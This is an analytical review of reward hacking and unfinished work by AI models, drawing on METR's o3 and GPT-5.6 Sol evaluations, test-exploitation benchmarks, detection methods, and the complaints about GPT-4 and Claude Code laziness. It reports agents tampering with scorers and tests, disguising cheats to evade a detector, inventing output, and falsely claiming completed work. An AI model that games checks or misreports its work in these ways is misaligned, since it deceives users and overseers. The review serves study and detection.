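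These experiments are now mainly of historical interest because the networks were tiny by current standards. The one that Pan and colleagues used as a trusted example in the highway task had a single layer of four units. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, GPT-5.6 Sol looked up answers more often at higher effort. That is consistent with the earlier experiments, but it doesn't show that larger models hack more, because the model's size stayed the same.

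### Comparing the reward with a hidden score

An experimenter can't recognise hacking from the reward alone, because a successful exploit and a successful solution both score well. Leike and colleagues therefore gave each of their grid environments a second score, the performance function, which measures what the designer wants and which the agent never sees. In the boat race, it counts clockwise laps and subtracts anticlockwise ones, so a boat that steps back and forth gets about zero.

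In another environment, the agent has to water tomatoes, each of which has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. The reward counts the tomatoes that look watered to the agent, while the hidden score counts those that are actually watered. If the agent steps onto a tile with a bucket, every tomato looks watered to it, but the tomatoes keep drying out.

The experimenter plots both reward and task performance during training. If neither rises, the agent hasn't learned much. If both rise, it is probably learning the task. If reward rises while performance stays low or falls, the agent has learned to earn reward some other way. The experimenter compares how the two curves move because a raw difference between points and laps means little.

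Leike and colleagues trained two kinds of agent for a million steps in each environment. In four environments, including the boat race and the tomatoes, both kinds earned high rewards but did poorly on the hidden score. The researchers ran each experiment 20 times and dropped the worst quarter of the runs, so the results describe agents that had learned to earn reward well and don't show how often a typical training run ends in an exploit.

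The environment that looks most like human slacking has a supervisor who is present in half the trials. The agent can reach its goal by a long path or by a shorter one across a forbidden tile. It loses 30 points for stepping on that tile if the supervisor is there, and nothing otherwise. Both kinds of agent learned to take the short path when the supervisor was away. This saved work, but it also earned more reward, because the agent lost 1 point for every step. The hidden score subtracts the 30 points whether or not the supervisor is present.

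Leike and colleagues acknowledge that such tests can seem unfair. They ask how an agent is supposed to know that the bucket only changes what it sees and isn't a clever solution, such as turning on a sprinkler. A low hidden score shows that the agent failed to do what the designer wanted, but not that it was shirking, because it may have had no way of knowing what the designer wanted.

Outside toy environments, designers can often measure true performance only occasionally. If they could measure it easily, they would probably use it as the reward. Pan and colleagues therefore tried to detect hacking without measuring true performance, by comparing a suspect policy's actions with those of a smaller policy that people had checked. They rated each detector by how often it would give a randomly chosen bad policy a higher warning score than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing would get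 50%. On the epidemic task, one detector scored 45.2% and another 88.1%, but the better one fell to 57.1% on a traffic task. Every detector they reported scored below 60% on at least one task, so none could replace checking the results directly.

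## Coding agents that pass the check without doing the task

Rewards for programming can be faulty even though a computer can run a finished program and check whether it works. Developers use RL to train language models on code partly because this check is possible. It is usually a set of tests, each of which runs the program on one input and compares the output with the right answer. The model gets a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

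### Why training reinforces any program that passes

Suppose the task is to write a program that adds up the prices on a receipt, and the three tests use receipts that total 12, 30 and 45. A program that adds the prices passes, but so does one that recognises the three receipts and prints 12, 30 or 45. An agent that can edit the test file can also pass by removing the comparisons with the expected totals. All three approaches earn a reward of 1, so GRPO gives them the same advantage and makes them all more likely.

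Over many attempts, training favours whichever approach passes more often. Suppose a model makes an honest attempt half the time and exploits the tests the other half, and its exploits pass 80% of the time. On a hard task where honest attempts pass 30% of the time, the average reward is 0.55. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the average advantage is +0.25 for exploits and −0.25 for honest attempts. On an easy task where honest attempts pass 95% of the time, it is −0.075 for exploits and +0.075 for honest attempts. Training on hard tasks can therefore reinforce exploiting the tests even when there is no penalty for effort.

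In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-8B to pass tests it could see. They regularly tried it on new problems during 120 steps of training, and another model judged whether each passing solution was honest. Depending on the training settings, 82–91% of the passing solutions were judged to be cheating, and only 5–8% of all attempts passed honestly. When the researchers heavily penalized detected cheating, that share rose to 27–32%.

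So the model could have learned to do much more of the work than it did. But Jiang and colleagues wrote their prompts to bring out cheating. They told the model to pass the tests "by any means necessary", and in one version they explicitly accepted programs that just printed the expected outputs. Before this training, the model cheated in only about 1% of attempts when given a neutral prompt and tests it couldn't edit.

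### METR's study of o3

The best-known evidence about finished models is METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, from June 2025. METR, which tests what AI models can do, ran OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on two suites of programming and AI research tasks, HCAST and RE-Bench. In one run, o3 was supposed to write a fast program but instead wrote code that fetched the right answer from the scoring program and stopped that program from timing it correctly.

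| Tasks | Runs | Runs with reward hacking | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCAST, all tasks | 1,087 | 8 | 0.7% |
| RE-Bench, all tasks | 128 | 39 | 30.4% |
| RE-Bench: speed up a training script | 21 | 21 | 100% |
| RE-Bench: build a system that solves programming contests | 28 | 12 | 42.9% |
| RE-Bench: speed up a graphics-chip program | 24 | 6 | 25.0% |

The RE-Bench total leaves out one task where METR couldn't tell whether o3 had cheated or forgotten the instructions. All 39 cases in that total came from the three tasks in the table, and all eight HCAST cases came from two kinds of task. Whether o3 cheated therefore depended heavily on the task, so we can't infer much about any particular task from an overall rate.

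The numbers are probably too low. METR read every run for the three RE-Bench tasks in the table, but for the other tasks it checked only runs with unusually high scores, which would miss failed attempts to cheat. On HCAST, another model flagged suspicious runs, which METR then reviewed by hand. When METR tried both methods on an older Claude model, each missed cases the other found. The figures come from an early version of o3, though METR saw similar behaviour in the version OpenAI released.

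Older agents such as the CoastRunners boat had no way of knowing what their designers wanted. To test whether o3 could tell what users wanted, METR showed it the plan to fetch the answer from the scoring program and asked whether this followed the user's intention. It answered "no" 10 times out of 10. On some other tasks, however, it reliably answered that its exploits were what the user wanted. The "no" answers show that o3 could recognise an unwanted shortcut, but because METR asked after the plan was made, they don't show that o3 considered the user's wishes before taking it.

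METR also added instructions to the training-script task and counted how often o3's first response planned an exploit, with 20 runs for each version.

| Added instruction | Planned an exploit |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The result will help Alzheimer's researchers, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

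A difference of 10 percentage points is only two runs, so none of these instructions clearly helped. METR acknowledges that o3 may have recognised the Alzheimer's story as invented, or may have treated the tasks as games in which finding a loophole is part of the challenge.

METR also pays people to do its tasks, with more money for better scores, and knows of only one person who cheated in the way the models did. But people have easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and METR occasionally catches someone doing that. People also have an income and a reputation to protect. The comparison shows that paying for high scores doesn't usually lead people to cheat as the models did, but it doesn't show how people would behave after being trained on thousands of tests.

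No reward depended on o3's scores. METR points out that o3's behaviour is evidence of what it learned in training. The invoice agent that keeps submitting empty reports after deployment is a similar case.

### When cheating spoils the measurement

A year later, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR normally estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Because the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended almost entirely on how METR counted the runs in which it cheated, METR couldn't measure the model's ability.

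| How METR counts a cheating run | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is nearly seven working weeks, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out, although the longest tasks in the suite take a person about a day. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. Counting a cheating run as a failure may underestimate the model, which might have solved the task without cheating. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding the cheating runs left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, which makes the middle estimate so uncertain.

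OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says that it did not change its conclusions in response to the review.

### What makes exploits more likely

Models trained with more RL seem to exploit tests more often. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step jobs, such as searching logs and speeding up programs, and checked the record of each run for shortcuts. The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same design and initial training as R1-Zero. After that initial training, V3 learned mainly from worked examples, while R1-Zero learned only by RL.

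Thaman treats this as strong evidence of an association but notes that the two models' later training differed in more than the amount of RL. In particular, R1-Zero never received the worked examples, which may have taught V3 what people consider acceptable. Their absence could explain the gap just as well as the RL could.

The published percentages also don't fit the sample Thaman describes. Each model did ten versions of each of four kinds of job, and each job had six steps. Even if every step counted separately, the lowest possible nonzero rate for one kind of job would be 1 in 60, or 1.7%, but the paper reports 0.4% to 0.8% for DeepSeek-V3 on each kind. The large gaps between models are more believable than the exact figures.

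In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its user wouldn't want. In four pairs of open models, the version with RL training in reasoning exploited the settings 32% to 170% more often than the version without it. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. This is consistent with training on tests mainly teaching models to exploit tests, though the exploitation may also spread to other misconduct. Part of the increase reflects skill, since some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the more complicated settings to exploit anything.

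Thaman also made a harder version of each job without changing the available shortcuts, and the exploit rate rose in all 13 models. It went from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the second increase is too small to be reliable by itself. When Thaman chained the steps of a job together, exploits increased sharply once the chain reached the fifth step, which was the first that the agent couldn't check for itself because the grader used hidden data.

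*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) makes existing programming tasks impossible by changing the tests to contradict the written instructions. A program can pass only by violating the instructions, so the pass rate directly measures cheating, and nobody has to judge whether an odd-looking solution is legitimate. The cheats ranged from editing the tests to redefining the programming language's operators.

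Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues included an impossible task outside programming contests, in which an agent had to summarise several articles but one of the task files was empty. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring program, saw that it checked only the format, and invented a summary of the missing article, which amounted to falsely reporting that the work was finished. When the instructions told models to skip any task they couldn't solve, exploit rates in this setting fell below 3% for every model except Grok 4, whose rate was 7%. Offering models a way out was less effective on the programming problems.

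Banning the exact exploit also reduced cheating in most models. In a sales setting where models could reach their quota only by logging invalid sales, the ban brought the cheating rate close to zero. METR's general instructions not to cheat may have failed partly because they didn't specify the shortcut. But developers who could identify every shortcut in advance could often remove the shortcuts instead of banning them.

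Agents may also cheat more when they can see the scoring program. o3 cheated more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, where it could read the entire scoring program, as on HCAST. METR suggests that seeing the program gave o3 the idea of bypassing it and made that easier, but RE-Bench also used different agent software and may be harder. Thaman tested protections more directly by hiding files that agents didn't need, locking down the grader, checking each step and randomising intermediate results. Together, these cut the exploit rate by 87.7%, from 6.5% to 0.8%. They barely affected the share of jobs done correctly, which went from 83.2% to 82.8%.

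### Agents that lose track of the request

An agent can also do the wrong work because the request influences its actions too little. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, examined this in simulated household chores, science experiments and online shopping. They trained seven models on worked examples and measured attention, the weight a language model gives each earlier token when computing the next one. During training, attention to the task description generally fell and attention to the current situation rose. The one small model they trained with RL showed the same change.

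Low attention doesn't prove that a model is ignoring the task, because later tokens can carry the same information. So Liu and colleagues also replaced the task with one that made the recorded next action wrong and left everything else the same. In most cases, models chose the recorded action more often later in training. One model correctly restated that two phones had to go in a safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

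They also replaced the task description with "xxxx" and told models they could ask a question. GPT-5.6 Sol acted without asking in 81.3% of its responses in the household setting, 36.7% in the science setting and 94.6% in the shopping setting. Some of this may be reasonable guessing, since the model could still see its earlier actions and might have inferred the task from them.

None of these tasks involved coding, and most of the training relied on copying examples rather than on rewards. But if the same thing happens to a coding agent, it might keep working on a failing test because the situation suggests it, even when the user asked for something else. This would look like cutting corners, but it would come from habit and might not save any work.

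### Do exploits save effort?

There is little data on how much work exploits take. METR's o3 study doesn't compare the length of honest and cheating runs. Thaman describes one job in which an agent had to find certain records in a large log. Doing this honestly took about eight tool calls, but o3 used only two because it found a file that already contained the answers and copied them. The job's instructions didn't forbid using the file, though, and a person might have thought it was there to help.

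In 72% of exploits by models that show their reasoning, the model gave a reason for the shortcut. One model that was about to tamper with a speed measurement wrote that this was "simpler and more reliable than rewriting the algorithm". Written reasoning isn't always an accurate account of why a model acts. Even if this explanation is accurate, it suggests two possible motives, saving effort and improving the chance of success.

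Thaman's harder jobs come closest to the test proposed for the invoice agent, a test that changes only the amount of work. The median number of tool calls in successful honest runs rose from 12 to 23, and exploits became more common. But the harder jobs also had tighter limits on time and memory, more misleading files and more hidden checks. These changes make honest work more likely to fail, so even an agent that cared only about passing would have more reason to cheat.

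A better test would make the job longer without making it riskier, for example by having the agent copy figures from 200 simple files instead of 10, with no time limit.

Saving effort is a poor explanation for why models cheat on impossible tasks. The quickest response is to stop and say that the tests contradict the instructions. A model that redefines the programming language's operators to pass the tests does more work than that. In the programming settings of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, models had up to three attempts to pass an incorrect test, and those that exploited it kept working when they could have stopped.

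More reasoning doesn't seem to reduce exploits either. All six models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested at both low and high reasoning effort exploited the settings more often at high effort, though for three of them the difference could be chance. But the two Claude models had exploit rates at or near their highest with no reasoning at all. Still, the overall pattern matches that of GPT-5.6 Sol, which looked up solutions more often at higher effort, and it is hard to explain if models cheat to avoid thinking.

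Some exploits take extra work. GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to METR's tests to find out what the hidden tests contained. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 also put a lot of effort into getting a test score.

Exploits can be shorter or longer than honest work, but they usually offer a better chance of passing. Pursuit of the score, or a habit learned because training rewarded scores, therefore explains exploits in general better than saving effort does. Agents may still use the shorter exploits partly to save effort.

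### Catching the shortcut

The simplest way to detect an exploit is to run the program on a second set of tests that the agent never saw. The receipt program that prints 12, 30 or 45 would fail on a new receipt totalling 50. Removing comparisons from the visible test file wouldn't help the agent either, because it can't edit the hidden tests.

In the data from Jiang and colleagues, this method misses most shortcuts when the model can edit the visible tests. The model attempted 2,478 shortcuts in that setting on problems set aside for evaluation, but only 333 of them, or 13%, passed the visible tests and then failed the hidden ones. The share was 79% when the model couldn't edit the tests. The method misses attempts that fail the visible tests and shortcuts that happen to pass the hidden ones. Failed attempts matter for measuring how often a model tries to cheat, even though they don't inflate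 its score.

A hidden test can also make an honest mistake look like cheating. Models trained with a strong penalty for cheating honestly passed the visible tests in 27–32% of attempts, but also passed the hidden tests in only 16–17%. More than a third of the honest solutions therefore had a fault that the visible tests missed.

Thaman used fixed rules to search the record of what each agent did, such as which files it read or changed. A manual check found three false alarms in 50 flagged runs and no missed exploits in 50 unflagged runs. With a sample that small, the rules could still be missing exploits in about 6% of unflagged runs. The average exploit rate was only 6.5%, so the rules could be missing almost as many exploits as they catch. Reading the agent's written reasoning wouldn't reliably reveal the missed exploits, because 28% of the exploits came without a stated reason.

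Jiang and colleagues instead looked for signs of shortcuts in the model's activations, the numbers that each layer of its network produces to represent what it is processing as it writes. They trained small classifiers to recognise activation patterns that went with shortcuts, then combined the results with simple features of the finished files, such as whether the tests had changed. This caught 99% of shortcuts while wrongly flagging 1% of other runs, and it added about 8 milliseconds. Asking the model whether it had answered truthfully and then reading its activations caught 91–93% at the same false-alarm rate.

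Even a 1% false-alarm rate can be a problem when cheating is rare. If 100 of 10,000 runs involve cheating, the detector catches 99 of them but also flags 99 honest runs, so half of its flags are wrong. The 99% figure also measures agreement with labels that came mostly from GPT-5.4. In a check of 305 runs, a person working with a language model's help agreed with 97% of the labels. The detector has mainly been tested on one small model, and it requires access to the model's activations, which outside testers often lack.

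A detector can also supply a penalty during training, but its size matters. If a passing program earns 1 and detected cheating loses 0.5, a detected cheat still earns 0.5, while an honest program that fails earns nothing. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, a penalty of this size left cheating at 81% of passing solutions, almost the same as with no penalty. A penalty of 10 reduced it to between 1% and 5%. Penalties can also teach a model to hide its cheating. When the researchers penalised shortcuts using a detector that checked only the wording of the code, the model learned to write them differently, and the detector missed 339 of 344 shortcuts.

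## Assistants that leave work unfinished

Many people who use a chatbot or coding assistant for everyday work complain that it stops early, leaves gaps or hands the job back to them. These users don't score the assistant, so it has no test to exploit. The cause of their complaints is hard to trace because outsiders usually can't see how a company trained its model, and the company can change a product's settings without retraining the model.

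### The "lazy" GPT-4 of late 2023

In November 2023, many ChatGPT users complained that GPT-4, the model behind the paid version, had become lazy. Matsakis (2023), in *Has ChatGPT really gotten 'lazy'?*, gives the example of Matthew Wensing, a startup founder. When he asked for a list of upcoming dates, the model suggested he try another tool. When he asked for about 50 lines of code, it wrote a few examples as a template for him to complete.

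On December 8, OpenAI (2023) replied through its ChatGPT account that it had not updated the model since November 11 and that the change "certainly isn't intentional". Users may still have noticed a real change, since Wensing's experience came after November 11 and the November version may have been lazier than the one it replaced. In another statement, quoted by CIO Dive, OpenAI said that separate training runs, even on the same data, can produce models with noticeably different writing styles and refusal behaviour. The company also said that the problem might affect only some prompts, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4*.

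Matsakis reports that two OpenAI employees blamed a known software bug for at least some of the trouble. She also points out that OpenAI saved money whenever ChatGPT did less, and that it had paused new subscriptions at the time because it lacked capacity. But she saw no evidence that OpenAI had planned the change.

Rewording a request sometimes got the work done, so the model had not lost the ability. A frustrated user may not be able to tell a change in behaviour from a loss of ability. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* explains that a change in behaviour can break prompts that used to work, which affects users much as a loss of capability would.

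The most useful measurements come from Aider, an open-source coding assistant that runs on other companies' models. Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* counts a model as lazy when it writes a comment such as "add logic here" instead of the code. In each of the test's 89 tasks, the model has to move a piece of code to another place in a large file. This is close to cutting and pasting, so a model that leaves code out is unlikely to be doing so because it lacks programming skill.

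| Model | Format for edits | Tasks passed | Tasks with lazy comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | Aider's older format | 20% | 12 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | Unified diff | 61% | 4 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | Aider's older format | 26% | not given |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | Unified diff | 59% | not given |

A unified diff is a standard format that lists which lines to remove from a file and which to add. Switching to it cut the number of tasks with lazy comments by two-thirds, so the model could write at least some of the code it had been leaving out. The model also passed about 36 more tasks, but lazy comments disappeared from only 8, so most of the improvement must have had another cause. Aider may have been able to apply the edits more easily.

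About 28% of the files were too long for the older model to read. On the rest, it passed about 36% of tasks in Aider's older format and 82% with unified diffs, compared with the newer model's 20% and 61% on the full set. The comparison favors the older model, since the longest files were probably the hardest, but it is consistent with the complaints that GPT-4 had become worse.

Some users tried telling the model that they were blind, had no hands or would tip it $2,000. In Aider's test, a prompt combining these appeals lowered the scores.

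In January 2024, OpenAI released an updated GPT-4 Turbo "intended to reduce cases of 'laziness'" (*New embedding models and API updates*, 2024). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, soon declared ChatGPT much improved, according to Nagpaul's *Sam Altman says ChatGPT 'should now be much less lazy!'* (2024). But Aider's *The January GPT-4 Turbo is lazier than the last version* found that the new model had a higher pass rate than its predecessor in the older editing format and a lower one with unified diffs. Pass rates don't directly measure missing code, so these results don't settle which model was lazier, but they do suggest that OpenAI had not clearly fixed the problem. In April, the next version seemed much more prone to lazy coding than either earlier model, according to Aider's *GPT-4 Turbo with Vision is a step backwards for coding* (2024).

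### Did the model take a winter break?

Some users suggested that GPT-4 had learned from human writing that people slow down in December. Rob Lynch, who worked at a legal data company, tested this by giving GPT-4 Turbo the same programming task many times, telling it that the month was May in half the runs and December in the other half. He reported that answers averaged 4,298 characters for May and 4,086 for December, with 477 answers in each group. A t-test gave a probability of less than one in four million that a difference this large would arise by chance.

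Ian Arawjo, a researcher at Harvard, objected that the t-test assumes a normal distribution, which the answer lengths did not have. He used a test suited to such data and found no significant difference, according to *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* (van der Watt, 2023). The t-test is usually reliable with samples this large even when the data are not normal, so his failure to find an effect matters more than his objection. CIO Dive reports that other users also had trouble reproducing Lynch's result.

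Matei Zaharia, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told CIO Dive that the model's training text from December might be less detailed, but that the effect was small enough to be due to chance. Even a real effect could not explain much, because the December answers were only 5% shorter, and a program can be 5% shorter without missing anything. Users had also begun complaining before December, and Aider was still finding lazy code in April.

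### An audit of Claude Code

In April 2026, the GitHub user benvanik (2026) posted a much more detailed complaint, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*. It reports an audit of 6,852 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from January 30 to April 1. The sessions include 234,760 tool calls, the individual actions an agent takes to read a file, edit it or run a program. Press reports credit the audit to Stella Laurenzo, a director in AMD's AI group.

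| Measure | Jan 30–Feb 12 | Feb 13–Mar 7 | Mar 8–23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Interruptions by the user, per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |
| Visible changes of mind, such as "oh wait", per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |

Editing a file without reading it can cause obvious damage. For example, the agent sometimes inserted new code between a function and the comment that explained it. The audit concludes that Claude was reasoning less and therefore choosing the available action that took the least effort.

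The share of changes in which the agent rewrote a whole file instead of editing part of it also rose, from 4.9% to 10.0%. The audit classifies this as a shortcut because it is quicker than working out a precise edit, but it does not always save work, since the agent usually has to write more text.

The user also wrote a script to stop the agent from quitting. When the agent ended its turn, the script searched its last message for phrases such as "good stopping point", "should I continue" and "not caused by my changes". If it found one, it made the agent carry on. The audit reports that the script did this 173 times in the 17 days after March 8 and never before then.

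That contrast is much weaker than it looks. The user added each phrase after a specific incident, so the script seems not to have existed during the good weeks. The zero count for those weeks means little unless someone also searched the older sessions, and the audit doesn't describe anyone doing so.

The script also counted phrases rather than unfinished work. If an agent correctly said that a fault was in the software before it made any changes, the script would still count that as dodging responsibility. The audit's categories add up to 149 cases, not 173, and its daily log adds up to 176. Of the 149, only 22 were attempts to stop early or put work off to another session, while 73 were about responsibility for faults and 40 were requests for permission to continue.

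Claude wrote the audit from logs the user supplied. This makes some of the supporting evidence less independent than it seems, though it doesn't make the counts wrong. For example, the audit treats Claude's admissions that its work was "lazy and wrong" as evidence, but Claude made them after the user had criticised it. Models often agree with a user's criticism, so the admissions may only repeat what the user already thought. The audit ends with an appeal from Claude to "give me back my ability to think", but Claude also writes that it can't tell from the inside whether it is reasoning deeply.

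The user's way of working changed too. In February, the user ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of one project. In March, the user ran between five and more than ten at a time across ten projects, and agents often started helper agents. If a helper read a file and the main agent then edited it, the edit might count as one made without reading. A person may also interrupt agents for different reasons when supervising ten instead of one.

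According to the audit, requests to the model rose about 80-fold, from 1,498 in February to 119,341 in March. The February figure is probably too low, because the user typed 5,608 prompts that month and each prompt normally needs at least one request. If February had one request per prompt, the increase would be about 21-fold. The audit attributes part of the increase to the larger workload and part to wasted effort, but it has no comparison group to separate the two.

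The percentages also imply only about 1,200 edits in the two-week good period, compared with almost 15,000 after March 8. A change from 6.2% to 33.7% is far too large to be chance, but the early edits may have come from a different kind of work.

### Anthropic's replies

The audit blames a change that Anthropic introduced gradually in early March, which hid Claude's reasoning from users. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting on Hacker News as bcherny, replied that the change hid the reasoning but did not reduce it. He added that Claude may have misread the logs because they no longer contained reasoning that had taken place.

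The audit's own figures support him on this point, since the reasoning had become much shorter before Anthropic hid it. The audit estimated the length of hidden reasoning from a signature attached to each block, which had tracked length closely while the reasoning was visible. The median was about 2,200 characters until February 8, 720 in late February, 560 in the first days of March and 600 once all the reasoning was hidden.

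For the earlier drop, Cherny pointed to two other changes. On February 9, when Claude Opus 4.6 launched, Claude Code began to use adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how long to reason at each turn. In early March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort. The first change matches the drop in reasoning better. The February launch also means that some of the good period probably came before the new model, so the audit may partly be comparing two models.

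Later in April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a month of complaints to three changes.

| Introduced | Change | What Anthropic found | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 4 | Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | Slightly lower intelligence in its own tests | April 7 |
| March 26 | A bug erased earlier reasoning at every turn once a session had been idle for over an hour | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools | April 10 |
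| April 16 | Word limit of 25 between tool calls and usually 100 in final answers | A 3% drop on one evaluation | April 20 |

Anthropic had lowered the effort setting because Claude sometimes reasoned for so long that the program appeared frozen. The company told users about the change, but most kept the new default. The bug came from an attempt to make idle sessions quicker to resume.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* finds that the symptoms in the audit closely match these causes. The dates match less well. The audit ends on April 1, so it contains no sessions with the word limit and only a week of sessions with the bug. The remaining cause is the lower effort setting, but most of the decline happened before Anthropic made that change. Reads per edit fell from 6.3 in the week of February 2 to 2.8 in the week of February 16. They were 2.5 in the week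 the setting changed and between 1.6 and 2.2 afterwards.

Adaptive thinking is a better candidate for the February decline, although Anthropic does not list it among the three causes. In a later reply, Cherny described five transcripts submitted by a user. Every request used high effort, but the model wrote no reasoning in the turns where it made things up, including a software version and a list of packages. The turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny said the data pointed to adaptive thinking giving too little reasoning to some turns, and suggested turning adaptive thinking off.

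This is a plausible explanation for at least some of the failures, but five transcripts from a dissatisfied user can't show how common it was. Cherny also didn't report how often turns without reasoning went well. One user said that turning adaptive thinking off made a huge difference, but the user who submitted the transcripts kept getting poor results.

Anthropic acknowledges that neither its staff's own use nor its standard tests reproduced the problems at first. Some staff were using versions of the program that differed from the public one, and a separate experiment hid the bug in most sessions. Anthropic's account may also be incomplete, since it omits complaints, reported by InfoQ, that Claude Code passed more work to Haiku, a cheaper model, than users expected.

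### Reports of work that was never done

An unfinished job does more damage when the assistant says it is finished. In Stuart Russell's story about the 80 files, Claude Code opened only 11 but falsely claimed to have finished, and backed up the claim with a full report. The user had asked it to fix problems as well as find them, so the false report could have left faults in the other 69 files, which nobody planned to look at again.

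OpenAI acknowledged that its Codex agent had falsely claimed to have completed work, and warned that such claims "may lead users to believe that critical steps…have been completed" (quoted in Nolan).

Claude Code could presumably have done the work, since it opened 11 of the files, whereas Codex's tasks were impossible. It may have left the rest unopened to save effort, but it might also have lost track of which files it had read, or treated an early summary as if it covered the whole set.

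Neither account gives a rate of false reports. To measure it, an experimenter could give an agent folders with known numbers of files, record which files it opened, and compare that record with the agent's final report. Varying the number of files while keeping each one easy would show whether false reports become more common as the job gets longer. Deleting the agent's notes halfway through some runs would show how much losing track contributes to false reports.

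Companies can make the same comparison in ordinary use, because the program that runs the agent already records its tool calls. That program could list the unopened files next to the agent's summary. This would catch a false report of this kind, whatever its cause, but not an agent that opened every file without checking any of them properly.

Giving the agent an acceptable way to report incomplete work may help as well, as it did in Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' article-summary task.

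### When small failures add up

An assistant can leave most long jobs unfinished without avoiding any work. Suppose it completes each item on a list with probability p, and a failure on one item has no effect on the others. The chance that it completes all n items is

pⁿ

If an assistant has a 90% chance of completing each item on a list, and misses are independent, it will complete every item on a five-item list 59% of the time and on a ten-item list 35% of the time. Even with a 99% chance per item, it would miss something in more than half of 80-item jobs.

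Ma and Liu use this calculation to interpret a 2024 study by Harada and colleagues, in which GPT-4o followed ten instructions at once only about 15% of the time. They suggest that the gap between 35% and 15% implies compounding errors. But the 90% figure was only an example, and a model that followed each instruction 83% of the time would also follow all ten about 15% of the time. According to Ma and Liu, the success rate roughly doubled when the model checked and corrected its own answer, which suggests that many of the failures were oversights it could fix.

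An assistant that stops early can have the same chance of finishing a list as one that skips individual items, but complete fewer items on average. If an assistant has an independent 10% chance of skipping each item on a ten-item list, it completes the whole list about 35% of the time and averages 9 items. If it instead has a 10% chance of stopping for good before each item, it still completes the whole list about 35% of the time, but averages only about 5.9 items.

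| On a ten-item list | All ten completed | Average number completed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of missing each item | 35% | 9.0 |
| 10% chance of stopping before each item | 35% | 5.9 |

The pattern of missing items is more useful than the success rate for working out why an assistant left work unfinished. Scattered gaps suggest oversights, while a list that is complete up to some point and empty afterwards suggests that the assistant stopped. An assistant with a 10% chance of missing each file would open 72 of 80 files on average, so occasional oversights can't explain why Claude Code opened only 11.

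In their own experiment, Ma and Liu asked GPT-4o for at least eight challenges in AI alignment, and it stopped after five. If it had an independent 10% chance of missing each item, it would miss three or more of the eight only about 4% of the time. On a physics question with five required topics, it left out two.

Ma and Liu's December 2025 paper concludes that laziness is pervasive, but its evidence is thin. The table of results has only five rows, from two models and three prompts. They measured coverage of the required topics partly by searching for keywords, which can miss a topic that the answer explains in other words. They report these coverage scores only for the first, shorter answers, so the results show that pushing the models usually produced more text, but not that it produced the missing parts.

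The simplest way to check whether an assistant can do the missing work is to ask for each missing item separately. If it completes them all, the problem was how it handled the long request. If it fails on the same items again, it probably can't do them, and calling it lazy would be a mistake.

### What the evidence says about causes

Settings affect how much work an assistant does, and users may not know a setting has changed. One developer in the Hacker News discussion said they lost about a day's work to the lower default before noticing it. But lower effort doesn't always leave work unfinished, as Xu and Wu found with office tasks. Anthropic expected only a slight loss from the change, and its tests may have contained too few of the long, difficult jobs that the audit describes.

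Anthropic's bug is a well-documented example of lost context. Claude kept working but no longer had access to the reasoning behind its earlier choices. The bug probably also used up customers' allowances faster, because the program had to reprocess text it would normally have stored. This kind of failure can look like carelessness while using more computation than doing the work properly.

A long conversation alone is not enough to make a model forgetful. Ma and Liu gave GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model 12 facts to remember, then added 400 to 800 words of distracting text at each turn. GPT-4o still recalled all 12 facts correctly when the test stopped after 142 turns, and the DeepSeek model did so after 200. However, the models could still read the facts throughout the test, whereas the Claude Code bug deleted the reasoning. Remembering facts is also easier than keeping track of a half-finished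 job.

Anthropic found the 3% drop from the word limit by removing lines from Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives its model, and testing the effect of each. This isolates the effect of the brevity instruction well, but the drop is small, and the test measured coding quality rather than unfinished work. Weeks of earlier testing had shown no harm, so the effect probably depends on the task. A length penalty in training can also make a model too brief, and a company can't undo that by deleting a line from the system prompt.

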